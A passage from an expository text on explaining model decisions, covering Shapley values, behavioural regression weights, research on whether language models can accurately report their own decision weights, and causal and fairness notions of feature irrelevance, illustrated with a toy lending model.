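For the lender, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and leave absent entries blank. A high-income homeowner receives an approval as soon as either income or home ownership appears. Home ownership comes before income in three of the six possible orders, so it adds 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.5, and so is income's. Purpose never adds anything. The full results are:

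| Applicant | Income | Home ownership | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, owns a home | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High income, no home | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Low income, owns a home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low income, no home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in each row are Shapley values, so they add up to the decision minus the decision on a blank form. Their mean absolute value over the 1,000 applicants is 0.25 for income and 0.30 for home ownership.

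These figures depend on leaving absent entries blank. If the researcher instead fills them with values from other applicants, every form is complete and the model never uses its fallback. The same formula then gives home ownership a value of 0.5 for everyone the model approves and −0.5 for everyone it refuses. Income, which was nearly as important as home ownership when absent entries were left blank, gets a value of 0.

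Chen, Covert and colleagues show that even the coding of a feature can change its Shapley value. In one of their examples, a researcher explains a prediction for a man by setting absent features to zero. Sex has a Shapley value of 0 if zero stands for male and −10 if it stands for female, although the two models make identical predictions. They note that researchers often average over many replacement cases because no single one is neutral. The two versions of the Shapley value tested on LendingClub loans differ in whether these cases have to match the features that are present.

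### What Shapley values cost for a language model

Three features form eight sets, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for the sections of company risk disclosures. The disclosures average five headings, and five headings require 2⁵ = 32 scores from a language model, which is feasible. A loan table with 21 features would require about 2.1 million.

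Researchers therefore sample. AlMarri and colleagues put the features in a random order, start from a typical background case and switch its values to the applicant's own, one at a time. With M features, this takes M + 1 predictions. They repeat it for B background cases and T random orders, so explaining K cases takes approximately

K × T × (M + 1) × B

calls to the model. With 21 features, four orders and five background cases, the cost is 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per case. They explained 250 cases from each dataset, which would come to 110,000 calls for this table. They estimate that another common method, which fits a weighted regression to sampled sets, would need about 2,205 calls per case. The 440 may be too low, because the rule they used to set the number of orders allows about two predictions per feature for each order, which would nearly double it. By comparison, necessity and sufficiency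 scores for Pawar's 18 features take 108 calls per client, at three trials each.

In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) limit computation by testing at most 800 sets of features per case, which is about 5% of the possible sets for a 14-feature table of personal incomes. They always include the sets that leave out just one feature and choose the others at random. To remove a feature, they delete both its name and its value, because deleting only part of an entry could leave a meaningless number in the prompt. A feature's score is the average result for sets that contain it minus the average for sets that do not. This approximates the idea behind the Shapley value without using its exact weights.

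*TabSHAP* compares the probabilities that the model gives to all possible answers before and after each deletion. It can therefore detect a change even when the decision stays the same, such as the drop from 95% to 65% that a necessity score misses. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the scores by deleting features in order of importance. The model's confidence in its original answer fell faster than when they deleted features at random or in the order suggested by a separately trained tree model. This result is encouraging, but the test is not fully independent of the scores, which are also calculated by deleting features and measuring how the probabilities change.

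Random outputs complicate the calculation further. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two ways of handling them. Storing the model's first answer for each set of input variables and reusing it saves calls and preserves the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Querying the model several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but takes more calls, and the values may no longer add up exactly to the output.

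### Behavioural weights from many decisions

Another approach is to collect many decisions and fit a simple formula that reproduces them. In its most common form,

output ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ,

and the behavioural weights are the coefficients b₁ to bₘ. Each is the average change in the model's output when one feature changes and the others stay the same. For a choice between two options, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which passes the same weighted sum through a curve to give a probability.

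Fitting a formula to the lender's decisions on the 1,000 complete forms, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, gives a weight of 1 for home ownership and 0 for income and purpose. The formula reproduces every decision. Fitting the same features to repayment instead gives a weight of 0.6 for income and 0 for home ownership. The same calculation describes the model when fitted to its decisions and the data when fitted to repayment.

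The fit depends on including the right features. If the researcher had no record of home ownership, income would have a weight of 0.8, because 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income applicants own homes. The formula would explain 64% of the variance in the decisions and look like good evidence that the model relies on income. Even with both features recorded, the researcher can tell which one the model uses only from the 100 applicants who have a high income but no home, or a low income and a home.

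An experiment can avoid this overlap by varying each feature independently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, using data modelled on a European freelance marketplace. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, covering every combination of the chosen characteristics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairings on a 10-point scale. They ran each pairing three times and averaged the scores, although scores differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairings.

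A linear regression on these characteristics explained 90% of the variance in the scores. Each weight is the change in score relative to a strong reference candidate. The largest was −2.25 points for having less experience than the project required, followed by −1.2 for having no reputation on the platform and −0.7 for skills far from those requested. Wanting to work remotely on an on-site project lowered the score by 0.5 points. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06, and names that suggested a woman or an Arab man had average effects close to zero.

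The size of each weight depends partly on the values in the experiment. The inexperienced candidates had one year of experience for a project that required five, and a candidate with four years might have been penalised much less. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave each daily rate its own weight and found that the model marked candidates down for charging either more or less than the client offered. With a single weight for daily rate, the two penalties could have cancelled out.

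In the hiring study, a weighted sum summarises the model's scores well. A random forest, which can represent far more complicated rules, explained 93% of the variance, only three percentage points more than the weighted sum. Chaudhary and colleagues object that one linear formula cannot capture how a model treats individual cases, and the weighted sum does leave out smaller patterns. For men with Arabic names, for instance, the penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller and the penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger. When the researchers asked the model to rank candidates side by side, it relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics. The weights may not hold for a different model, task or set of profiles.

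Researchers can also fit weights to decisions about text if they first describe the text with named features. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers to questions. The models chose the better answer overall and also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted its overall choices from its attribute comparisons.

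The fitted weights were stable within each judge. When Cao and colleagues estimated them separately from two halves of the data, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 would be perfect. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. To test whether this was because the judges saw different qualities in the answers, the researchers also fitted every judge's choices to one shared set of attribute comparisons. The correlation was then 0.575, and the formulas predicted choices about equally well, with an accuracy of roughly 82%. Differences in perception therefore cannot explain most of the differences in weights. Correctness had less weight than following instructions in one version of Google's Gemma model, and less than empathy in another.

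These weights are weaker evidence of causation than those from the hiring study, because Cao and colleagues did not vary the attributes independently, and qualities such as clarity and detail can overlap in real answers. A stable weight on clarity means that clarity reliably helps predict the judge's choice. Establishing that clarity also changes the choice would require rewriting an answer to be clearer, keeping the rest of its content the same, and running the judge again.

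## Self-reported importance and where the report comes from

When asked what matters, the lender's model ranks income first, home ownership second and purpose last. Whether this ranking is right depends on the question asked, because different questions about importance have different correct answers.

### What the question asks

Three questions are common, and the lender's model should answer each differently:

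- Which features matter for predicting repayment? This is a question about the data, and the model's ranking is correct, because it matches the order of the label associations.
- Which features mattered to your decision on this applicant? For any complete form, the correct answer is home ownership alone. For an applicant who left that entry blank, it is income.
- Which weights do you use in general? On complete forms, home ownership has all the weight. A list of weights cannot express the rule that income takes over when the entry is missing.

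The wording that Li and colleagues used is closest to the question about the data, and Pawar and colleagues asked about single decisions.

A question about importance can sound like a question about values rather than past decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, asked people who had just made a series of choices to report the weights they had used, and told them not to judge afresh how important each attribute was. A house buyer may sincerely believe that schools matter most but have chosen by price. Similarly, a model asked "How important is income?" may describe good lending practice, in which case its answer wouldn't be evidence about its own decisions.

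### How researchers ask

A model can report importance as a ranking, a score or a direction. A ranking gives the order of the variables but not the size or sign of their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer used two kinds of score, neither of which has a sign. One was a rating from 1 to 9 for each attribute, which allows a person to call everything extremely important. The other was a set of percentages that had to add up to 100, so giving more to one attribute left less for the rest. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for a number between −100 and 100, which shows both the size of a weight and whether a higher value counts for or against an option. AlMarri and colleagues asked only for the direction.

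A model's report can also depend on when it is asked. A model asked before it decides can only state a policy, and its decision may follow that statement if the statement stays in the conversation. When a model gives reasons and a decision in one reply, the reasons can influence the decision if they come first, or be chosen to fit it if they come afterwards. A model asked later in the same conversation can read its earlier decisions and work out what they have in common, which it can't do if the question is asked in a fresh conversation.

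In the lender example, earlier decisions may not help much. Income and home ownership point to the same decision for 90% of applicants. If the conversation contains ten randomly chosen applications and decisions, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them distinguishes a rule about income from a rule about home ownership. With 50 decisions, the chance falls below 1%.

Researchers also choose whether to give respondents a fixed list of feature names or let them use their own words. Plunkett and colleagues required the exact names of five attributes and dropped any answer that omitted or invented one. Free answers are harder to score because someone must decide whether "financial stability" means income, home ownership or both. However, a fixed list can suggest answers the respondent would not otherwise have given.

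An older experiment on people found that their self-reports were a poor guide to what had influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked an open question about their reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons like "Tide is the best-known detergent". When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports were also inaccurate. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

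### Three possible sources of an answer

A model's answer could come from general knowledge of the subject, from inference about its own visible choices, or from access to its own decision process. These sources lead to different predictions:

| Source | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Models with different rules give the same answer, which is accurate only if the rule is a conventional one | Give the model an unconventional rule, or ask a model that never learned the rule |
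| Inference from visible choices | The answer is accurate only if the conversation contains enough choices, and an outsider who sees them does equally well | Ask in a fresh conversation, or show the choices to an outsider |
| Access to the decision process | The answer is accurate even for an unconventional rule and in a fresh conversation, and it changes when the rule changes | Combine an unconventional rule with a fresh conversation, then change the rule and ask again |

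The lender's model most likely drew its ranking from general knowledge, because a textbook on lending would suggest the same ranking. A model that approved everyone who wanted a car could also give this ranking. So could a model that did decide by income, and its answer would then be accurate even if it had no access to its decision process. The accuracy of a report therefore doesn't show where the report came from. A model can also combine sources, for example by starting from general knowledge and adjusting its answer after reading its last few decisions.

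### The case against people's reports

Psychologists have used the same tests on people for decades. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own mental processes.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

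Another study compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Students read an emotional scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the passage predicted almost the same effect. One would expect both groups to make the same mistake if they relied on general ideas about what moves readers.

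Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some studies another cause may have mattered more than the one the researchers varied. They expected people to report accurately when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, because general knowledge then gives the right answer. Named features in a table are usually noticeable and often plausible, so accurate reports about them would not contradict this view.

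### What people know about their own weights

Cash and Oppenheimer's method, which they call the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, compares the weights that people state with those that their choices reveal. In the first study, participants made 14 choices, each between three homes that differed on six attributes, such as commute time and size. A statistical model then estimated how much each person valued each of five levels of every attribute. Writing Uⱼ for a person's values for the levels of attribute j, the revealed weight is

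weight of j = 100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ),

where the sum runs over all six attributes. As in the hiring study, the weight depends on which levels the experiment includes, so a person or a model that answers with a wider range in mind can seem mistaken when it is answering a slightly different question.

The average correlation between revealed and stated weights was 0.54 for percentages and 0.50 for ratings. In a second study of homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, the averages were between 0.45 and 0.51. The format made no significant difference.

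These correlations are more impressive than they look, because even the people Cash and Oppenheimer simulated as following their stated weights exactly had correlations averaging only 0.59 to 0.65. This is presumably because 14 choices give a rough estimate of six weights. Simulated people who chose at random scored about zero. Real participants had more room for improvement on a different measure. Their stated and revealed weights implied different choices in 14–17% of cases, compared with 6–7% for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge.

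The way Cash and Oppenheimer calculated the correlations also helps to rule out general knowledge as the explanation. For each attribute, they checked whether people who said they gave it more weight actually did. If everyone had given the same conventional answer, the answers would not have varied and so could not have correlated with anything. A correlation across attributes for one person does not rule out general knowledge, because that person could score well just by knowing that most buyers care more about price than garden size.

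Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, calculated correlations for each person and used outside observers to control for general knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted both a weighted sum of all the attributes and simpler strategies, such as deciding by a single attribute, and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum.

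The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44, much lower than the observed values.

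Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned money for accurately estimating that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower than the participants' own by 0.17 and 0.25. General knowledge and inference from choices can therefore produce fairly accurate reports, but the people who made the choices knew something more. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, but they accept that people could have used other knowledge about themselves, such as memories of past choices.

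These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues showed participants the attributes in a table and told them in advance to notice how they were choosing, whereas the shoppers had no particular reason to think about the stockings' position. People may know how they weigh the facts in front of them and still miss an influence they would not have suspected.

### Language models on the same task

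*Worth the Weight* applies the Knowledge of Weights method to language models. In it, 436 people and several models chose between homes with six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had given each attribute. ChatGPT4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In a second study, ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. The paper concludes that models can have accurate knowledge of their own decision-making, and that this ability is relatively new.

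The improvement matters to anyone who uses such reports, but general knowledge could explain much of it. Language models are trained on much text about what home buyers want. If a model chooses homes by conventional weights and also reports conventional weights, its reports will be accurate even if they have no connection to its choices. Testing whether the reports reflect the model's own choices or general knowledge requires weights that general knowledge would not predict.

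### Random weights

Plunkett and colleagues created such weights by fine-tuning two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each decision-maker chose the option whose attributes, measured on a common scale, had the higher weighted sum.

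The models learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The training examples contained the options and the choices, but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate behavioural weights from those choices. These weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the rules.

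To obtain self-reports, the researchers showed a model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute in deciding, but told it not to reveal the decision. They did this ten times for each decision-maker, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the answers. The correlations between reported and behavioural weights are in the first row:

| Reports compared with behavioural weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
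|---|---|---|
| After learning the random weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary decisions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary decisions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

General knowledge cannot be the main source of the reports because the weights were random, and knowing what most people want from a condo does not help in guessing what this Macbeth wants. The models learned the random weights imperfectly, however, so some of their original, conventional preferences may have survived in both their choices and their reports. Those preferences can explain very little of the accuracy, because the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' weights (second row). The models also could not have inferred their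 weights from visible choices, since each report came from a conversation that contained no choices by the model.

A correlation of 0.54 is still moderate. It means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the behavioural weights, so a single reported weight could be far from the behavioural weight.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The weights in the test group were random and unrelated to those in the training group, so the models could not have copied the answers and must have become better at reporting weights they had already learned from choices.

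The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The models chose according to their ordinary beliefs, for example about which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports about random weights also made the models' reports about these choices more accurate, which Plunkett and colleagues take as evidence that the benefit generalises.

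This transfer is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the models have access to their decision process, because with ordinary preferences both the choices and the reports could again come from general knowledge. The training may have taught the models to turn their beliefs about a character into numbers on the required scale, which would raise the correlation without improving their access to their own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues also tested the transfer only on choices between options with a few numerical attributes.

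### Introspection or stored knowledge

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection. Training a model on Macbeth's choices could have created both a rule for choosing condos and a separate stored description, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". The model could then report the description without examining how it decides. The report would be accurate because the same training produced the rule and the description.

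Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that cannot be inferred from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just use them. They call Plunkett's study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. In their view, it does well on the first condition but leaves the second open, because the model may be retrieving a stored fact. They add that the weights are hidden only from someone who sees a single conversation, since an outsider who can ask the model for thousands of choices can estimate them, as Plunkett's study did.

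*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models introspect. It discusses Plunkett's experiment alongside related work in which models that had learned to take risks could describe themselves as risk-seeking. In one version, researchers made the model risk-seeking by adding a single fixed pattern to its internal activity, and its self-description still changed accordingly. The paper takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from introspection. Singh and colleagues would presumably reply that one internal pattern can affect both choices and self-descriptions without the model representing it as a state of its own.

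Looking inside the model can settle part of this disagreement. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals researchers can inspect. They looked for grounding as well as faithfulness. A report is grounded if the process it describes is what causes the report.

Learning to decide was much easier than learning to report. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose by the random weights, but only the largest showed signs of reporting them accurately. In one training run, the largest model followed the weights quite reliably long before it could describe them. Early on, the correlation between its behavioural weights and the targets was already 0.82, while the correlation between its reports and its behaviour was only about 0.25. Later in training, these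 correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the newly trained weights contributed to decisions and which to reports. They compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter trained on the same choices. The similarity between the decision and report patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

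This makes it less likely that accurate reports come from a description stored entirely apart from the decision rule, but a model could still use one stored preference both to decide and to report. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the test cannot establish where an individual model's reports come from. A model with a low score may have reported accurately by unrelated means.

This evidence concerns general weights, which stay the same from one decision to the next. It does not establish whether a model can report what influenced a particular decision, such as one about an applicant whose form triggered the fallback to income. Evidence on whether models can detect passing internal events is less encouraging. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked the models about it. The models'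 answers were no better than guessing, although simple classifiers detected the alterations from the same internal activity with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on models' special access to their own states as mixed.

For someone who only wants accurate weights, a stored description may be good enough while the rule stays the same. But if the lender retrains its model to approve applicants by income, or adds an instruction to ignore home ownership, a stored description could go out of date, while a grounded report should change with the rule. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes this in its definition of grounding, which requires that changing the property a report describes changes the report. The lender can check this by asking the same question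 before and after the change and comparing both answers with the model's decisions.

### What a numeric rating measures

Asking a model for a number can also affect what is being measured. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask*, using ratings of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than of feature importance. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. At every turn they asked for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy the model was, and removed the question and answer before continuing.

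Probes measure a model's internal activity along a direction that separates, say, happy replies from sad ones. Probe readings taken before the question had little to do with the ratings. Where there was a clear positive association, they explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. For readings taken after the question, just as the model began its answer, the figure was 13.6%.

The question itself typically moved the internal state by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message from the user. An unrelated question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Artificially shifting the internal state along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they mostly reflected the state after the question, while researchers usually want to know the state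 before it.

The ratings were not specific either. Of the four probes, the one for the rated state was the most closely associated with the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Neither problem shrank as the models got larger, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the most capable systems.

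The weight a model gives a feature is more stable than a mood. Plunkett's experiment estimated the behavioural weights from separate conversations, so asking the model to report its weights could not have affected the choices used to check the report. Reports on a single past decision are more vulnerable to interference from the question, because it has already changed the model's internal state by the time the model answers.

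Martorell and Bianchi's checks for specificity are easy to adapt to feature importance. Across many models or decision rules, the reported weight for income should correlate more strongly with the behavioural weight for income than with the behavioural weight for home ownership. The reported ranking should also depend on whose decisions the question is about. If the lender's model gives the same ranking for itself and for a typical loan officer, but its decisions follow a different rule, the ranking probably comes from general knowledge about lending.

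## Variables that are meaningful but not causes

The lender's model ranks income as the most important variable, which is correct for repayment but not for the model's own decisions. Meaningful feature names make it easy to confuse what predicts repayment with what affects the model's decisions. For example, people can easily think of reasons why homeowners would be reliable borrowers, and may mistake a plausible reason for a cause.

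### Cause of the outcome and cause of the output

"Does home ownership matter?" can be a question about the effect of owning a home on repayment, or about the effect of the home ownership entry on the model's decision. On complete forms, the three features divide like this:

| | Affects repayment | Does not affect repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry affects the decision | (none) | Home ownership |
| Entry does not affect the decision | Income | Purpose |

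Changing an entry on the form shows only how that entry affects the decision. To learn how home ownership affects repayment, someone would have to change who owns a home, for instance by giving houses to randomly chosen renters, and then see who repays.

The difference matters when applicants respond to the rule. Suppose 200 of the 450 low-income renters buy homes to qualify. The model now approves them, but still only 40 of them repay, so its accuracy falls from 74% to 62%. The necessity score of home ownership is still 1 because the model has not changed.

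Editing the income entry on the form does not change the decision, but if higher pay allows people to buy homes, an actual pay rise can eventually turn a refusal into an approval.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would B have been different in this particular case?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about the internal workings of language models largely unverifiable. Counterfactual claims about a model's inputs are easier to check. If a model always gives the same answer to the same form, a researcher can rerun one applicant's form with one entry changed. Researchers cannot run the same test on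 a borrower who defaulted to see whether they would have repaid as a homeowner.

### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues organise these distinctions by asking what it would mean for a feature not to matter. They call each answer a "null importance", by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics, which states what the absence of an effect would look like. Their five main kinds give different verdicts on the lender's features:

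| Kind of irrelevance | Meaning | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on the feature | Irrelevant on complete forms | Relevant |
| Marginal | The feature alone has no association with the label | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information about the label to the other features | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best achievable predictions are as good without the feature | Relevant | Irrelevant |
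| Causal | Changing the feature in the world leaves the distribution of outcomes the same | Relevant | Irrelevant |

Purpose is irrelevant in every row. A feature can also be functionally irrelevant locally, meaning that the output does not depend on it near one particular case.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the function under study produces the outcome exactly, no feature can be determined from the others, and some technical continuity conditions hold. Most deployed models make mistakes, so they do not produce the labels exactly, and the result does not connect their sensitivity to a feature with that feature's association with the labels. The result is more useful when the outcome is the model's own decision, which a deterministic model does produce exactly. This is why a regression on past decisions can identify the features a model uses, as long as those features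 vary separately.

The equivalence fails when features duplicate information. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two features are always equal and the function takes their average. For example, a lender could average annual income and monthly income, after converting them to the same scale. Changing either entry alone would change the output, but neither adds information about repayment once the other is known.

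Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide only if the class of models contains the true probabilities and the penalty for errors is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Squared error does not meet the second condition because it depends only on the predicted average. Suppose the label is the amount repaid, and self-employment makes that amount more variable without changing its average. Self-employment is then informative about the label, but using it does not reduce a model's squared error.

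Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when a variable's values are assigned at random. If a lottery had allocated the homes, owners and renters would repay equally often, and home ownership would be irrelevant in both senses. Without a lottery, income affects both who owns a home and who repays, so ownership is associated with repayment even though it has no effect on it.

A feature can also be conditionally irrelevant even though it causes the outcome. If education affects repayment only by raising income, it adds no information about repayment once income is known, but giving people more education would still increase repayment.

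Marginal and conditional irrelevance can differ even when features are independent. In the MONK-1 puzzle, for example, a1 and a2 are marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant.

Raskutti and colleagues tested common importance methods on ten simulated datasets with 18 features each. In one, every useful feature had a highly correlated proxy that the true formula did not use. Ranking by correlation with the outcome gave the proxies substantial importance. Knockoffs, a method that tests for association given the other features, scored the proxies close to zero and separated them from the useful features better as the sample grew. In another dataset, the formula averaged two nearly identical features, as in the income example. Shuffling gave both high importance, while removing one feature and retraining gave little importance to any feature.

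The same disagreements appear in real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish ductal from lobular breast tumours, using 300 molecular features of 461 samples. The forest's output changed sharply with the level of the protein beta-catenin, so a method that measures such changes ranked the protein highly. Knockoffs found no association between the protein and tumour type once the other features were known. They gave high importance to one microRNA, although the forest's output barely changed with its level. A biologist using these rankings to choose molecules to study would have chosen different ones depending on the method.

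### Fairness as the irrelevance of a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not affect how people are treated. Raskutti and colleagues show that well-known definitions of fairness require the attribute to be irrelevant in different senses.

The lender's applicants fall into two groups of 500, A and B. Group A has 300 people with high incomes and group B has 200. Among people with the same income, home ownership and repayment do not depend on the group. The form does not record which group an applicant belongs to.

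| Criterion | What must hold | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decision is unrelated to the group (marginal) | Fails: 58% of A approved, 42% of B |
| Equality of opportunity | The decision is unrelated to the group among people who repay (conditional) | Fails: 79% against 68% |
| Equalised odds | The same also holds among people who do not repay (conditional) | Fails: also 32% against 21% |
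| Individual fairness | Changing the group alone leaves the decision the same (local functional) | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Intervening on the group leaves decisions the same (causal) | Depends on why incomes differ |
| Proxy fairness | A feature reveals nothing about the group beyond what the other features reveal (conditional) | Home ownership passes, income fails |

Even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B, which meets equalised odds but not demographic parity.

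The lender satisfies individual fairness because its model does not use group as an input. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that removing a protected attribute is not enough because other features can encode it indirectly. Home ownership does so here, since 58% of group A own homes, compared with 42% of group B.

The proxy criterion flags income but not home ownership, because income explains the whole relationship between home ownership and group. But the model uses only home ownership, so the criterion misses the one feature through which group differences affect its decisions.

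Ferrara also recommends testing whether decisions still depend on the group after accounting for legitimate features. This lender would pass if income counted as legitimate, because in both groups it approves 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income applicants. But the model never used income on these forms, which shows that a feature can explain a disparity statistically without affecting the decisions.

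Counterfactual fairness depends on facts that are not in the table. If belonging to group B lowers people's pay, for example through discrimination by employers, it also lowers their chance of approval, and the lender fails the test. If group and income both reflect where people grew up, changing the group alone would not affect approval, and the lender passes. Raskutti and colleagues state this criterion for a whole population. The usual definition is stricter and requires that the same individual would have received the same decision in the other group, which is a claim on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

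### Dividing credit between correlated features

Researchers who use Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, disagree about what to do when features are correlated. The dispute is over the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. Let S be the set of known features, x_S their values and f the model. The two competing definitions are

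conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional method fills in the missing entries from applicants who share the known values. The interventional method fills them in from all applicants, which breaks any link between the known and missing features.

Take a high-income homeowner. With nothing known, both methods start from the overall approval rate of 0.5. Learning that the applicant owns a home raises the expected output to 1 under either method. Learning only that income is high raises it to 0.9 under the conditional method, because 90% of high-income applicants own homes. Under the interventional method it stays at 0.5. Averaging over the two orders, the conditional values are

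income: ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2

home ownership: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3,

and the interventional values are 0 and 0.5. The same calculation for all four types of applicant gives:

| Applicant | Conditional: income | Conditional: home | Interventional: income | Interventional: home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, owns a home | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High income, no home | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
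| Low income, owns a home | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, no home | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

### The case for each method

Supporters of the interventional method object to crediting a feature that the model does not read. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, propose a rule called Dummy, under which a feature must have a value of 0 if changing it never changes the output. The conditional method breaks this rule when it gives a refused low-income renter a value of −0.2 for income, which wrongly suggests that reporting a higher income would have helped. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also favour the interventional method, arguing that the question is about the causal effect of inputs on the output.

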